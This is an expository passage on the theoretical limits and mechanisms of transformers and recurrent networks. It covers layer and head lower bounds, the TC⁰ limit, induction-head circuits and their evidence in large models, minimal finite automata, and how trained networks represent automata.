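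Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first such proof for more than one layer that relies on no unproved conjecture. Their task chains L functions, each taking the previous result and one more piece of the question as input. The function that the network must apply last comes first in the prompt. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind today's language models, a position can't attend to later ones, so the network processes the list of that function's values before it reaches the information that determines which value it needs.

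They proved that L layers fail at this task if H·d·p is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is now the length of the prompt. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do it with a parameter count that grows only as a power of log n. This is a striking result about depth, but it doesn't rule out any model that anyone would build. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so if H·d·p is again 8,192, the result applies only to prompts of at least 2³³²⁸ tokens, a number with 1,002 digits.

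If every position can attend to every other, as in an encoder, the number of layers needed grows only as log L. Chen and colleagues explain that they had to restrict the proof to decoders because a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on the limits of logic circuits, which computer scientists have sought for decades.

### Limits for any fixed number of layers

Another approach compares transformers with logic circuits made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the tasks these circuits can do when the longest path through the circuit has a fixed length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

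A transformer with a fixed number of layers and precision that grows as log n can do only tasks in TC⁰. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof of such limits. A small block of gates can compute each operation in a layer, with majority gates handling the averages over n positions. Stacking a fixed number of these blocks still gives a circuit of fixed depth.

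If a transformer's precision stays constant as inputs grow, it is limited to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ doesn't contain parity, so no fixed number of layers can compute parity at every input length. This obstacle disappears once the precision can grow as log n, because TC⁰ contains parity.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every task that a computer can do in polynomial time. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't establish which everyday computations transformers can't do, and researchers usually assume an unproved conjecture to name one.

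Peng and colleagues prove a limit of this kind by assuming L ≠ NL, a conjecture about memory that most experts believe. They observe that a computer can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers using memory that grows only as log n, where n is the input length. If the conjecture is true, deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal takes more memory than that, so no such transformer can solve this problem for every input. The result applies only above some unknown input size.

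These limits apply to a network that answers in one pass or after very few written steps. With chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps, and each new token becomes part of the input for another pass, so the number of layers no longer limits how many operations it can do in sequence. To find the parity of a long string, for example, a model could write down the running parity after each bit, so that each new token depends on only two symbols. The five-parameter adder benefits in the same way when it works out a carry from the digit it has just written.

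Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer can imitate any step-by-step program running on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step. To find the symbol under the machine's reading head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers with simplified attention can do exactly the tasks that can be done in polynomial time. But log n written steps are too few for tasks outside TC⁰.

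One layer can also solve the composition problems if it writes out intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues note that writing out the L intermediate results is enough for their task. However, Peng and colleagues proved that for long enough chains of functions, the number of steps one layer must write grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)).

| What the network can't do | Assumptions | What removes the barrier |
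|---|---|---|
| Induction | One layer, limited precision, right on every input | A second layer |
| Parity of k + 1 bits | One layer, k heads, no feedforward part, right on every input | One more head, or a large enough feedforward part |
| Composing two functions | One layer, limited precision, random facts | Writing down the intermediate result |
| Composing L functions | L layers, limited precision, no attention to later positions, no written steps, right on every input | One more layer, or L written steps |
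| Tasks outside TC⁰ | Fixed number of layers, precision of log n, at most about log n written steps, right on every input | Many more written steps, for tasks that take polynomial time |

### A budget without a mechanism

A lower bound supports the claim that no network of a given type with less than a certain amount of some resource gets every input right. It rules out every way such a network could do the task with less than that amount, but it doesn't single out any of the ways that remain.

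Two networks can both have the minimum number of heads and still compute the same function by different steps. To compute two-bit parity, a single attention-only layer needs at least two heads, and two are enough. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, both heads respond gradually to the number of ones, and the sum of two fractions changes sign where the parity changes. Hsu and Xu describe another two-head solution, which they credit to Viswanathan. One head detects whether both bits are 1, the other detects whether at least one is, and subtracting the first result from the second gives the parity.

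The INDEX proof shows that in every one-layer network that solves the induction task, Alice's partial sums must be different for each of her 2ᵏ possible strings, or Bob would sometimes be wrong. The sums therefore contain all k of her bits, including the k − 1 that Bob doesn't need. The proof doesn't show how the network picks out the right bit, and for two-layer networks it doesn't even show that the sums contain all k bits.

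## Induction heads: from a two-layer minimum to a mechanism

The induction task is the best-known case of a finding in small networks carrying over to large ones. Researchers found a circuit for the task in two-layer transformers, and a later proof showed that a small one-layer transformer cannot perform it. Attention heads that behave like those in the circuit also appear in models with billions of parameters.

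### The circuit

Suppose a network has read A C A C A B A and must predict the next token. The most recent earlier A is at position 5, and B follows it, so the correct output for the induction task is B.

In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies its token, so each position then holds both its own token and the one before it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
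|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | C | A | C | A | B | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | C | A | C | A | B |

In the second layer, a head at the final position compares A with the predecessor stored at each position, and positions 2, 4 and 6 match. The head attends to the latest match and copies the token at that position, B, to the output. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for building this by hand, in which a tiny bonus for later positions breaks the tie.

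If the head instead spreads its attention evenly over the three matches, it outputs C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which is how often each has followed A. This version is a statistical induction head.

A standard attention head can't do this in one layer. When it compares the final A with position 6, that position holds only its own token, B, and its place in the sequence, with no information about the A before it.

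Elhage and colleagues (2021) found the circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by analysing the weights of small, trained attention-only transformers. Induction heads appeared in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer models. Since ordinary training produced these heads, the finding suggests that two-layer models can learn the circuit as well as implement it, at least at that size.

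### What the 2022 study showed in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to better predict later text. It measures this ability as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

Tracing a circuit through the weights is much harder in large models with feedforward layers, so researchers defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that token's score.

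"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In the same window, the in-context learning measure rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better, as expected, at finishing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

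In small attention-only models, ablations showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their argument there rests largely on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves, and for some models they had only 15 snapshots of training. They also raise a rival explanation, that models might learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They call their evidence on large models correlational, and they offer only as a hypothesis the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

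The behavioural definition also limits the evidence, because a head can pass both tests without using stored predecessors. Finding heads that pass both tests in a large model therefore doesn't show that the model contains the circuit in the table.

### Other ways to do it with two layers

The one-layer lower bound doesn't choose among two-layer solutions, and there are several.

One alternative circuit uses position to find B. In the first layer, a head at the final A attends to the previous A and copies its position number, 5. In the second layer, a head attends to position 5 + 1 and copies the B there. Erasing what the first layer wrote at position 6 can distinguish this circuit from the predecessor circuit in the table. The predecessor circuit can then no longer find B, but the position circuit can.

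Yang and colleagues describe another design, for a version of the task where the answer is the symbol that most often follows A. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols and compares the counts for pairs that start with A. In the example, AC occurs twice and AB once, so it outputs C. This is practical only for small alphabets, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs.

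Training can also produce a two-layer circuit that pools pairs instead of looking up matches. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for the next state given the current one.

With more than about 94 chains in the training set, the networks formed statistical induction heads and could predict sequences from new chains. With fewer, they memorized the chains and learned to recognize which one had produced a sequence. In the memorizing networks, the second attention layer averages an encoding λ of every neighbouring pair of states:

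φ = average of λ(previous state, state)

The last feedforward part then predicts the next state from φ and the current state. To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence produced by one chain and pasted it into a run on a sequence from another. The network's predictions then fitted the chain φ came from.

This averaging circuit can also predict sequences from new chains without any induction head. It needs diverse training data and room in φ for about 100 numbers, one for each pair of states. Gibson and colleagues showed this in a simplified model and in a transformer whose second attention layer they forced to attend evenly. So even among two-layer networks, induction heads are not the only solution to the statistical version of the task.

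Whether a network learns an induction head depends on the data and on chance. With 94 chains, some random seeds formed an induction head early and others never did. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the training of the induction circuit without changing the architecture, the boundary between forming an induction head and not forming one moved to roughly twice as many chains. Near the boundary, the circuit a network ended up with therefore depended on which one formed faster.

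### One layer with a different attention rule

Attention scores each position by comparing a list of numbers computed there, the key, with a list computed at the position being updated, the query. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys so that each one could include part of its neighbour's:

new keyⱼ = s·keyⱼ + (1 − s)·keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. If s is 0, the head compares the final A directly with the token before each position, so one layer is enough. This is a very small convolution, an operation that mixes each position with its neighbours.

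With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The change supplied the ingredient that the first layer normally provides, so that layer was no longer needed. This is good evidence that induction causes the improvement in small models. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction is the minimal mechanism for it, though larger models may also use others. The proof of the one-layer bound does not apply to the modified models, because Alice's keys would depend on Bob's symbols.

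*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) adds to each query and key a multiple of its difference from the query or key at the previous position. A one-layer model with this rule reached 83.4% accuracy on associative recall, a related lookup task, against 1.2% with standard attention. Maitra credits a comparison between the tokens before the two positions, which seems wrong because induction has to compare the current token with the token before the earlier position. The expanded formula also contains that comparison, so the result may well still hold.

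The two-layer minimum therefore holds for standard attention, but not necessarily for other architectures. A large model that mixes neighbouring positions in some other way could be very good at induction without containing the two-head circuit.

### Do longer contexts need more heads?

The previous token alone is often not enough to predict the next one. In a Markov process of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. A network can estimate the next symbol's probabilities by finding every earlier place where the same k symbols occurred in the same order and checking what followed.

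The obvious design uses k heads in the first layer, which look back 1, 2 and so on up to k positions, and a head in the second layer that matches all k symbols. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments that seemed to confirm that two-layer networks need about this many heads. But when the team trained networks with one head per layer for longer, two-layer networks learned processes up to order 4, and three-layer networks learned order 8, the highest order tried.

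They also give constructions with one head per layer. In a network without feedforward parts or normalization, each layer can double the number of symbols a position holds, so depth needs to grow only as log k. Their formula, log₂(k + 1) rounded up, seems to leave out the final matching layer. For k = 6 it gives three layers, which their lower bound rules out for this kind of circuit.

Three layers are enough for any k with feedforward parts and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each. Both designs pack the last k symbols into a single weighted sum.

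Suppose k is 2 and the text ends in C A. With weights of 1 for the latest symbol and 3 for the one before, the final position holds

1·A + 3·C

An earlier position immediately after C A holds 3·A + 9·C, which has the same proportions as the query, 1·A + 3·C. Attention multiplies matching entries and adds the products, so this position scores 1×3 + 3×9 = 30. But a position after C C holds 12·C and scores 3×12 = 36, so the head would attend more to the wrong position. Layer normalization fixes this by scaling every sum to length 1. The correct position then scores 1 and the wrong one about 0.95, and a large multiplier widens that gap enough for the head to attend mostly to the correct position.

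The final position needs a sum that includes its own symbol, while earlier positions need a sum of only the symbols before them. The three-layer design uses a separate layer to compute each sum. In the two-layer design, one head computes the sum of the preceding symbols, and the feedforward part converts it into the sum for the final position by removing the oldest symbol and adding the current one.

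In both designs, each parameter needs a number of bits that grows with k, plus the logarithm of the input length, so a longer context requires more precision instead of more heads.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound, on two assumptions. The network has no feedforward parts or layer normalization, and every layer before the last attends by position alone, whatever the symbols are. Under these assumptions:

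- a two-layer network with k − 3 or fewer heads in its first layer cannot form a head that matches all k symbols
- a network with one head per layer cannot form one either if it has 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers or fewer

The position assumption fitted a network they trained on order-1 data, but at higher orders attention depended somewhat on the symbols. The bound also applies only to this k-symbol induction head, not to the prediction task. They point out that an attention-only network that did the task below the bound would have to use a significantly different mechanism.

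The intuition about k heads was roughly right for one circuit in one restricted type of network. Using it to predict how many heads a standard transformer needs for long contexts would have given the wrong answer, because the k-head construction proved only that k heads are enough.

There is less evidence on whether training finds this construction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that in a two-layer network trained on order-3 data, the first head attended to the three previous tokens with steadily changing weights and ignored the rest, as in the construction. The paper's proof about training covers only order 1. It also assumes that most of the network is fixed at good values and that only the first layer's position scores and the strength of the second layer's attention are trained.

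### Evidence from large language models

In-context learning covers much more than the induction task, so the 2022 hypothesis went further than the transfer premise. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the hypothesis by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding those outputs to a model's internal values can make the model do the task, such as giving antonyms, even when the prompt has no useful examples.

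They removed chosen heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on prompts with ten worked examples. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads score highly as both types, so they also removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

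In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. A researcher who studied only that model would have greatly overestimated the role of induction heads in the larger ones.

The comparison reverses on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses. The two kinds of head may also be related, since many function-vector heads in the Pythia models started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

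In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the original task by studying copying in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. Concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word, even when that word spans several tokens, and carry its meaning.

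The models had to continue lists of ten words by copying or translating them. Without their token induction heads, the models could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate. Removing the concept induction heads instead made them worse at translating but didn't affect random copying. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it instead. The results of removing token heads were less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

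The transfer premise mostly holds for copying random tokens, which is close to the pure induction task, because most of these large models depend on heads like those in the small ones. For ordinary English words, the models have a second mechanism that works when those heads are removed. A large model can therefore contain a small network's mechanism without needing it for the same kind of task.

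There is strong evidence that large models have induction heads, but neither study shows whether these heads work by the two-step circuit in the table. Yin and Steinhardt identify induction heads by where they attend, and Feucht and colleagues identify token induction heads by how much their outputs raise the probability of the next token. A head that found its target by position, rather than by using stored predecessors, would pass both tests.

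## Finite automata: when every solver must contain the smallest one

The lower bound for the induction task leaves several two-layer circuits possible. Minimality reveals much more about finite automata, which are far simpler than transformers. Every task that a finite automaton can do has exactly one smallest automaton, and any larger automaton for the same task becomes the smallest one when we remove its unused states and merge some of the others. Part of this result also holds for recurrent networks of any size.

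### Prefixes and their futures

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a fixed table gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The DFA accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The set of all strings it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA. For example, tracking whether a binary string has an even or odd number of 1s takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing.

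The number of states an automaton needs to recognize a language depends on which prefixes it must distinguish. A continuation w distinguishes two prefixes u and v if exactly one of the strings uw and vw is in the language. If no continuation distinguishes them, u and v are equivalent. For parity, 1 and 0100 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones.

Suppose a DFA reaches the same state after two prefixes u and v that are not equivalent. Then there is a continuation w for which exactly one of uw and vw is in the language. The DFA passes through the same states while reading w in both cases, so it gives uw and vw the same answer and is wrong about one of them. A correct DFA therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent prefixes.

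One state per class is also enough. If u and v are equivalent, then so are ua and va for any symbol a, because if a continuation w distinguished ua from va, then aw would distinguish u from v. The class of a prefix and the next symbol therefore determine the next class, which is enough to define the transition table. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957: a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and its smallest DFA has one state per class.

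### Merging a larger automaton into the smallest one

In any DFA for the language, all the prefixes that lead to a given state are equivalent, so once we drop the states that no string reaches, we can label each remaining state with a class. If a state is labeled with the class of u, reading a leads to a state labeled with the class of ua. Every class appears as a label, because every prefix leads to some state. Merging the states that share a label therefore produces the smallest DFA.

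If the original DFA already had the minimum number of states, each label appears only once and no states are merged. So two minimal DFAs for the same language can differ only in the names of their states. This uniqueness does not hold even for the tiny XOR networks.

As an example, consider the task of reading a binary number from left to right and accepting it if it is divisible by three. Adding a digit d to the end of a number n turns it into 2n + d, so the remainder on division by three is all that an automaton has to track. Suppose someone builds a wasteful automaton that tracks the remainder on division by six:

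| State | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | no |

To find the states to merge, we start with two groups, the accepting states {0, 3} and the rest {1, 2, 4, 5}. Reading a 1 takes states 1 and 4 to an accepting state but takes 2 and 5 to a rejecting one, so the larger group splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. No symbol splits the groups any further. The three groups correspond to the three remainders on division by three, and all three states are necessary. For example, the strings 1 and 10 must lead to different states, because appending a 1 to each gives 11, which is three and must be accepted, and 101, which is five and must be rejected.

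The six-state automaton also tracks whether the number is even, which the task doesn't require. The theorem guarantees that the six-state automaton contains the three-state one, but it doesn't limit what else a larger automaton may track.

Determinism is essential here. A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. For the language of strings that end in 10, one design has three states that record how much of "10" the automaton has just read. Another design also has three states but connects them differently. It can stay in its start state on any symbol, or move on a 1 to a second state, from which a 0 leads to the third. It accepts if the string ends there.

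Neither can have fewer states. An accepting path for the string 10 visits three states, and if two were the same, cutting out the loop would make the automaton accept a shorter string, which it must reject. The labelling argument fails for the guessing design because every prefix can lead to its start state, including prefixes that are not equivalent.

### What a recurrent network has to keep apart

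With h for the hidden state and x for the input symbol, a recurrent network computes:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), answer = g(hₜ)

If the network has the same hidden state after u and after v, its hidden states and answers will also match when the same continuation follows both. A network that is right on every string must therefore have different hidden states after two prefixes that are not equivalent. This is true whatever the network's size, weights or training, so we need no transfer premise. We can label the hidden states with classes as before, although a network with real-valued units may have infinitely many hidden states for each class.

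The argument assumes that earlier symbols can affect later answers only through the hidden state. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens directly, so it doesn't have to step through states this way.

The theorem also assumes that the network is always right. If we know only that it is right on strings of up to 20 symbols, then unless some continuation distinguishes two prefixes within that length, we can't conclude that the network separates them. Different hidden states may also be extremely close together, so a researcher with a probe could fail to tell them apart even though the network satisfies the theorem.

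A recurrent network that solves the task therefore contains the information about which class the current prefix belongs to. Interventions on the whole hidden state show no more than this. If we paste the hidden state from a run on v into a run on u, the network goes on to answer as if it had read v, just as the minimal automaton would after the same change of state. This happens in every recurrent network that solves the task, because the hidden state is all it carries forward, so the result is no evidence about how the network encodes the class or calculates the next one.

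To test whether a binary number is divisible by three, one network could look up each new remainder in a table with six entries. Another could place the remainders 120 degrees apart on a circle. At each digit, it would double the angle, then add 120 degrees if the digit was a 1. Both networks contain the same three-state automaton, but most people would say they use different algorithms.

Networks that solve the same task can also differ greatly in their number of units. Suppose the task is to decide whether the tenth bit from the end is a 1. The minimal DFA has to remember the last ten bits, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A network can do this with ten threshold units, by storing one bit in each and shifting the bits along by one unit at every step, or with 1,024 units, one for each combination of ten bits. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages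 as RNNs*, discuss families of languages for which the number of units can grow as the logarithm of the number of states.

Most automata don't have such a convenient structure. In *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (1991), Alon, Dewdney and Ott proved that the smallest number of units that is enough to build any automaton with m states grows at least as fast as (m log m)^(1/3) and no faster than m^(3/4). The lower bound follows from counting, because specifying an arbitrary transition table takes about m log m bits, while K interconnected threshold units can behave in only about 2^(K³) different ways. Under mild restrictions on how the units connect, both bounds become proportional to m.

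Indyk improved the upper bound in 1995. Svete and colleagues report that, for an alphabet of fixed size, his construction needs a number of units proportional to √m, and that some automata need that many. These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the ten-unit network with 1,024 states. The size of the smallest network for a particular automaton depends on its structure as well as its number of states.

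### Looking for automata in trained networks

Researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks around 1990. They collected hidden states from many strings, grouped nearby ones into clusters, and recorded which cluster each symbol led to. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes these attempts as highly successful on simple artificial languages. It also credits Casey with a 1996 proof that if a network handles a regular language robustly, the arrangement of its hidden states must match the language's automaton. Robustness matters because the basic argument allows differences between hidden states so small that a little noise would erase them.

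A larger test gave a less tidy result. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 random regular languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a network on 1,000 strings, half in the language and half not. They made the negative examples hard by swapping or shuffling characters in valid strings. They then trained decoders to predict the minimal DFA's state from the network's hidden state.

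Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFA grew. Even a nonlinear decoder with more than enough capacity never fitted its training data perfectly. Accuracy improved more when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few DFA states into "superstates" than when they merged states at random. For example, in a simplified language of email addresses, two DFA states both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. The decoder couldn't separate the hidden states for one from those for the other.

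This result is probably consistent with the theorem. The two states are distinct in the minimal DFA, so some continuation distinguishes them, and a network with the same hidden state for both must be wrong on some string. These networks probably were, because Michalenko and colleagues trained them only to a threshold accuracy. A network that treats all runs of letters alike could make few mistakes on a sample of 1,000 strings. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that nearly correct networks contain a coarser automaton than the minimal one. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the study probed the hidden states with a decoder but didn't intervene on them.

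### States that merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data, so they could watch it develop. Their main network had 100 ReLU units, and its task was to give the parity of the bits so far. They trained it on every string of up to 10 bits. It went on to give correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

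Early in training, the extracted automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, in effect memorizing the answers. Once the training error was close to zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite and every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then fell suddenly, at all lengths at once. The two hidden states in each of the 103,460 merged pairs agreed on all future outputs. By the quotient argument, a network that is always right can merge only such pairs.

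It isn't obvious why training would merge anything, because the tree already fits the data. van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity. If one hidden state gives a wrong output and a nearby one gives the right output, moving the first towards the second reduces the error. They model two nearby states that agree on all later outputs in the training data and find that the pair merges if

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

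Here m is the length of the shorter of the two prefixes, N is the number of continuations they have in the training data, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor, below 1, by which each step initially shrinks the distance between hidden states, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. The formula predicts that longer prefixes merge more easily, and that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments matched these predictions. With too little data or larger initial weights, networks still fitted all their training strings but kept the tree and were right only half the time on strings of 100 bits.

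For parity, it is easy to see why a finite automaton generalizes. If a training string of at most nine bits leads to each state, the training data also cover what happens after one more bit. A 1 must flip the output and a 0 must leave it alone. Once this is true at every state, it stays true for strings of any length. (The extraction method treats hidden states as the same when they are merely very close, so small differences could in principle build up.)

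van Rossem and Saxe also claim that a finite learned automaton is guaranteed to be right for any regular task if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. That seems too short. For divisibility by three, it would mean strings of up to three digits. The strings 100 (four) and 10 (two) both need the answer "no", and the data contain no continuation of 100, so nothing prevents the two from merging. A network that merged them would treat 1001 (nine) like 101 (five) and wrongly reject it.

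The automaton extracted from the trained parity network had many more than two states, partly because short prefixes tend not to merge. Hopcroft's algorithm, a fast version of the splitting procedure used above for divisibility by three, reduced it to the minimal two-state automaton. Networks trained on random automata with up to seven states gave similar results. So training can produce a network that solves the task at every length tested and contains the minimal automaton, even though the automaton it uses has redundant states.

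### From the smallest network to a program

Redundant states make a network harder to read, which is a reason to search for a small one. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues searched for small recurrent networks for 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last five items. Each network used one feedforward network to update its hidden state and another to compute the answer. An automatic search varied the length of the hidden state and the width and depth of both feedforward networks. It trained each design from five random seeds and looked for the smallest design that scored perfectly on a test batch of 65,536 examples with at least one seed.

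The sizes the search found are only upper bounds, like the addition records. Keeping a running total modulo 7 takes an automaton with seven states, and modulo 8 takes one with eight. The search found a hidden state of 4 numbers for modulo 7 and 67 for modulo 8. One extra automaton state can't plausibly need 63 more numbers, so the difference probably reflects how hard the networks were to train.

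The result also depends on which part of the network the search prioritizes shrinking. For the parity of the last two bits, the search found a network with a hidden state of one number but a feedforward layer 229 units wide. For the parity of the last three bits, which seems harder, it found a network with a hidden state of two numbers and a feedforward layer only five units wide.

Even the small networks had weights that looked random. One reason is that when the update is linear, we can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the other weights to compensate without changing the network's answers. Michaud and colleagues therefore transformed each network into a standard form where possible. They then grouped its hidden states into clusters, interpreted the clusters as bits or integers, and produced a Python program by searching for short formulas that reproduced the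 transitions and outputs.

Without the standard form, the program for summing the last five numbers had five interlocking update formulas with constants such as 480 and −187. Using the standard form gave a program that stored the last five numbers, moved them along by one place at each step and added them up. Both programs came from the same trained network and compute the same function, so even a single small network doesn't determine which description of its mechanism to use.

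The method produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer a program from example lists, solved 30 of the 62, but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The choice of tasks favours the method, because Michaud and colleagues discarded any task their networks could not learn perfectly.

For binary addition, the network receives one bit of each number at a time, starting with the units, and must output a bit of the answer immediately. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry. The resulting program was the ordinary method of adding with carries, and Michaud and colleagues used the program-verification tool Dafny to prove it correct for all ten-bit inputs.

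The quotient argument explains the four clusters. The hidden state must distinguish the two possible output bits, because the network computes its output from that state, and the two possible carry values, because the next output depends on the carry. Any recurrent network that adds perfectly in this format must therefore contain the carry. The 36-parameter transformer can add without detecting a carry because it reads both numbers in full before it writes anything.

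Some of the failures occurred because the task doesn't fit a finite automaton. In the majority task, the network must output the symbol that has occurred most often so far. Two prefixes made up of different numbers of ones are never equivalent, because appending the right number of zeros to both leads to different correct outputs. There are therefore infinitely many equivalence classes, so no finite automaton can do the task at every length. According to Michaud and colleagues, the networks represented the information with a continuous quantity, which their method could not convert into a short list of states.

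## Shortcuts: how transformers avoid running the automaton step by step

A recurrent network has to carry the automaton's state forward in its hidden state, but a transformer can look back at every earlier token. A transformer also has far fewer layers than a long input has symbols, so a 12-layer transformer that applied one transition per layer could process only 12 symbols.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can reproduce the states of any finite automaton exactly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the input length. They call such a solution a shortcut if its width also grows no faster than a power of the input length, which rules out networks that memorize every possible input.

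### Combining transitions in a tree

In the automaton for divisibility by three, each digit applies a function to the current remainder. We can write that function as a list of the new remainders for old remainders of 0, 1 and 2, in that order. The list is (0, 2, 1) for the digit 0 and (1, 0, 2) for the digit 1.

A network can combine these functions before it knows which remainder they will apply to. Take the digits 1 and 0, in that order. Starting from 0, the 1 leads to 1, and the 0 then leads to 2, so the combined list begins with 2. Doing the same for the other two starting remainders gives (2, 0, 1). For the eight digits 10110101, which is 181 in binary, the network needs three rounds:

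| Round | Combined functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10: (2, 0, 1); 11: (0, 1, 2); 01: (1, 2, 0); 01: (1, 2, 0) |
| 2 | 1011: (2, 0, 1); 0101: (2, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 10110101: (1, 2, 0) |

The automaton starts at 0, and the last function sends 0 to 1. This is correct, since 181 = 3 × 60 + 1.

Each round doubles the number of symbols a function covers, so 100 symbols take seven rounds and a million take 20. This works for every finite automaton, and the width depends only on the number of states.

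Running the automaton step by step would give the remainders 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1. The tree skips several of these. For example, it never works out the remainder after six digits, because it combines its function for the fifth and sixth digits with the last two digits rather than with its function for the first four.

### Counters and memory units

One attention head and a feedforward network can compute parity from the total number of ones, without using a tree or computing the parity of any shorter prefix.

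Divisibility by three has a similar solution. Appending a digit d turns the remainder r into 2r + d, and modulo 3, multiplying by 2 is the same as multiplying by −1, so each new digit flips the sign of everything before it. The remainder is therefore an alternating sum of the digits, modulo 3, with a plus sign on the last digit. In 10110101, three ones have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, so the remainder is 3 − 2 = 1. A network can compute this with two counters. One tracks whether a position is odd or even, and the other adds or subtracts the digit accordingly, modulo 3.

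Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be simulated by a chain of simple machines, each reading the input and the states of the machines before it. Some are memory units, which hold the last value written to them. In the others, every input rearranges the states without merging any. An automaton is solvable if the only rearranging machines it needs are counters modulo a prime number.

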